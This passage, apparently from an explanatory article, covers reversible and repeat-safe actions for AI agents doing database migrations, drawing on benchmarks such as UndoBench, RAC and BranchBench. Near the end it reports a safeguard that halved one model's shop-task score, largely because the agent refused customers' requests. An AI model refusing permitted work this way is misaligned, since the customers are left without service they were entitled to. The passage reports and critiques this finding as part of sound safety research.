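A check that compares only the starting state with the state after the undo would pass this result, so the runner's test on a copy also has to add data before it runs the undo.

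Files and Git had similar problems. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight cases. In Git, an agent made a commit and a colleague then made another. The usual command for going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

A safer undo first checks that the agent's change is still the latest one. If the agent changed Ada's surname from "Lovelace" to "King", it would look like this:

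```sql
UPDATE users SET last_name = 'Lovelace'
WHERE id = 42 AND last_name = 'King';
```

In the tests, updates of this kind restored the old value when other rows had changed in the meantime. When someone had changed the same row, the update matched no rows and left the newer value in place, so a person would have to decide which value was right. Each test used only two sets of sample data, and the other writer always finished before the undo began. The tests did not cover the harder case, in which both write at the same moment.

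Other work may also depend on a step's result without changing it. In *DART*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times from an outdated calendar and then sends invitations. If the program reverses only the first step, the invitations still give a time that may not be on the corrected list. Their program, DART, tracks which steps used which results and blocks a rollback that would leave later work relying on an undone result.

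In an audit of 47 failures, DART allowed 35 rollbacks, none of them unsafe, and blocked 12, all correctly. With only 35 cases, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as about 10 percent. DART needs people to write down in advance what each step reads and produces, so in the `users` example, somebody would have to know about the invoicing program.

When DART blocks a rollback, it runs the whole task again. That isn't harmless if the second run sends everyone another invitation.

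### Why each step must be safe to repeat

An agent that loses the connection after sending an ALTER TABLE can't tell whether the step worked, like an agent waiting for a bank's reply to a payment.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested this situation on 12 tasks, including payments, cloud deployments and a schema migration. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, so that they could separate agents that failed to recover from agents that couldn't do the task at all. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if the agent completes the normal run of pair *i*, and *Fᵢ* be 1 if it completes the run with the fault. Otherwise each is 0. The recovery rate is then:

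> Σ *CᵢFᵢ* / Σ *Cᵢ*

In the main study, agents completed 83.5 percent of 2,880 normal runs. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7 percent of the pairs they could otherwise complete (1,124 of 2,406). Simply retrying the command produced a duplicate effect in 53 percent of trials. In a task that pays a bank dividend, every retry added a second entry to the ledger.

The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With plain retries, they recovered 21.5 percent of the time, about half the rate of the small models. The test software automatically retried each failed call up to three times, so a more capable model had little chance to prevent the duplicates.

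The timing of the fault mattered a great deal. For the four tasks that Sah and colleagues could interrupt at all three points, the newer models recovered as follows:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a unique reference for each request | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the result first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

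One of the four is a schema migration, which changes the structure of a SQLite database and then writes an audit log. With plain retries, the small models completed it in 48 of 80 normal runs and recovered in 25 of those 48 after a lost confirmation. SQLite rejected the second attempt at the schema change, so nothing happened twice, but the other 23 runs still did not end in the required state. In a later test, a program first checked whether the schema already had the change, and all 48 recovered.

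The newer models recovered in none of 282 cases in which the fault interrupted the migration halfway through. The interruption left a partly finished structure that didn't match the database's own records, and no method included a way to repair it. Checking first can reveal a half-finished change, but the agent then needs a command to complete it.

For the first step of the name split, PostgreSQL has such a command:

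```sql
ALTER TABLE users
  ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS first_name text,
  ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS last_name text;
```

The command does nothing if both columns exist, and adds the missing one if only one exists. PostgreSQL checks only the names, so the plan still needs a separate check that both columns hold text. The backfill shown earlier is also safe to repeat, because it skips rows that are already correct. Repeating a step that adds 10 euros to every balance is unsafe, because the second run adds another 10 euros.

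The unique references helped little in the main study because only three of the 12 tasks had a server that recognized them. When Sah and colleagues made every server reject repeated requests, the newer models recovered without creating a duplicate in 741 of 762 cases (97 percent), compared with 33 percent when most servers ignored the references. In these tests, how the tools handled repeated requests mattered far more than which model was using them.

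UndoBench has only 12 independent tasks, and repeating each one many times does not make up for that. It tests retrying far more than undoing. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the tasks came with no undo actions.

### Do agents do better with a plan made in advance?

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between agents that choose each step as they go and agents that plan first. It tests four setups: an agent that chooses one step at a time; the same agent with instructions on how to recover from failures; SagaLLM, which plans the whole task first and pairs each action with an undo; and the paper's own system, RAC.

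RAC lets the agent choose freely but records every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that can do the job. If neither works, it undoes everything in its log, latest action first, and tells the agent what happened.

On τ²-bench, the free agent succeeded in 82 percent of the airline tasks, with or without the recovery instructions, while SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded in 97 percent. The gap was wider on the telephone company tasks, where the free agent succeeded in 45 percent, SagaLLM in 100 percent and RAC in 99 percent.

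Perera and colleagues then added three problems in which tools fail in ways the task description doesn't mention. With three attempts at each, the successes were:

| Arrangement | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Free agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC was well ahead with the weaker model, but with the stronger one it only matched the written instructions. Nine attempts are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences. SagaLLM's scores are especially uncertain because its published code failed to run, and Perera and colleagues had to repair and partly rebuild it.

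In the hardest problem, which is also the most relevant to migrations, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. With GPT-5.4, all four arrangements failed all three attempts.

Planning everything in advance was also slow. On one scheduling problem that every arrangement solved, the free agent took 17 seconds and SagaLLM took almost 11 minutes. On a problem with a permanently broken machine, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits, and it made ten new plans and performed about 34,000 unnecessary undo actions before giving up.

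This is evidence against long plans that have to restart after every surprise, but a staged migration rarely has to restart. SagaLLM cancels bookings because half a trip is useless, but if the backfill in the name split fails, the site keeps working with the new columns partly filled. The agent can fix the fault and continue the next day without undoing anything.

None of these studies gave the same agents the same tasks with and without an enforced staged plan. SagaLLM attaches an undo to each action, but it doesn't require irreversible actions to come last or get separate approval. PostgresAI tested its gate on changes that models in PGAIBench had already written, so no agent had to plan in stages. The evidence is partial, so one can only estimate whether requiring staged plans would reduce damage and how much work it would prevent.

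### Can databases supply enough copies?

Testing each step and its reversal requires copies of the database. Copying a 600 GB table each time would be slow, so some databases offer branches, which are writable copies that share unchanged data with the original.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tested whether branches can keep up with agents. It simulated five kinds of work, such as software development and data cleaning, in which agents repeatedly create a branch, change it, examine the result and keep or discard it. In DAPLab's March 2026 tests, no system finished all five within two hours.

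The two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt, had opposite weaknesses. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, runs queries fast because each branch has its own computing power, but creating a branch took up to 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching between branches took up to 1,500 times as long. Dolt, a database with Git-like version control, creates branches almost instantly, but its reads took 5 to 4,000 times as long once branches and changes had built up.

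In the software development test, five agents each made 20 rounds of schema and data changes. Dolt finished all 100 rounds. Neon finished 25 because it allowed only 20 active branches at once. DAPLab notes that Neon describes this as a soft limit.

By September, *Git4Data* (2026) had reported a newer system that finished four of the workloads up to 18.5 times faster than Dolt on about 47 million rows. With ten times as much data, the software development workload took 2.9 times as long, and the search for the cause of a failure took 13.5 times as long.

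These limits matter most for agents that explore hundreds of alternatives. A staged migration needs one copy for each rehearsal, so even repeated tests of all six steps in the name split would stay well under 20 active branches. BranchBench's lack of other users on the database is a more serious gap for migrations. An ALTER that would hold up every login in production can run instantly on a quiet branch, so the rehearsal also needs realistic traffic.

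### Objections to requiring reversible plans

**The labels may be wrong.** To check their list, Waghmare and Sufi had 150 of the tools rated again. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, only 75 matched the list, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The check was hardly independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI model had proposed them.

Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the scale. For R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, but for the three levels between them only 17 of 80 did. Sufi agreed on one of the 31 tools listed as exactly restorable. Of the 65 sampled tools that the gate would have allowed without approval, 36 would have needed approval under Sufi's ratings.

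This is another reason for the runner to test each undo method, whatever its label. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's own tests, the documented undo for the Git command labelled R1 worked in the ordinary case but lost Git's record of an unfinished merge. Until an undo method passes such a test, the runner should treat the step as irreversible, which means more requests for approval.

**Undo can't reverse a disclosure of private data.** A staged plan offers little protection, because the disclosure has to be stopped before the first step that reveals the data. Companies therefore have to limit what agents can read and where they can send it. A recovery system can also hide the problem. If RAC finds no undo for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, so it could treat sending an email like printing a line on the screen. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error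 for every tool without an undo would also interrupt harmless ones. A list like the runner's, which treats any unlisted command as irreversible, would avoid both problems.

**The undo itself can fail**, and there is little evidence on this. Sah and colleagues include faults during an undo in their classification but did not test any. In RAC's published procedure, if one undo action fails, the program stops and reports an error, leaving earlier actions in place.

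Expand and contract reduces this risk because rolling back usually requires only reinstalling the old program. When rolling back also requires running commands, they should be safe to repeat, like the reverse backfill for `name`. If that backfill stops halfway, running it again finishes it.

**People would have to approve too much.** In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the gate triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without one. Saving a copy of a file before changing it, so that the change counted as restorable, eliminated only one request. People who answer these requests all day are likely to stop reading them.

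The gate added only nine requests in 1,209 runs, though, compared with a rule that requires approval for every write. The burden also depends on the task. A customer-service agent changes bookings and orders in almost every conversation, while the name split has one planned irreversible step in about four months. If the runner can test the other steps itself, requiring separate approval for the DROP adds little work.

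**These checks slow agents down and leave some tasks unfinished.** POLAR cut one model's score in the shop test from 0.46 to 0.21, seemingly largely because it refused customers' requests. Asking the customer to confirm a return would make more sense than blocking it. Kang and colleagues built such an option, but their surviving records don't show how well it worked.

Most of the delay in a migration is waiting, which takes little of anyone's time. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how hard the data would be to replace, as with the signed contracts and the thumbnails.
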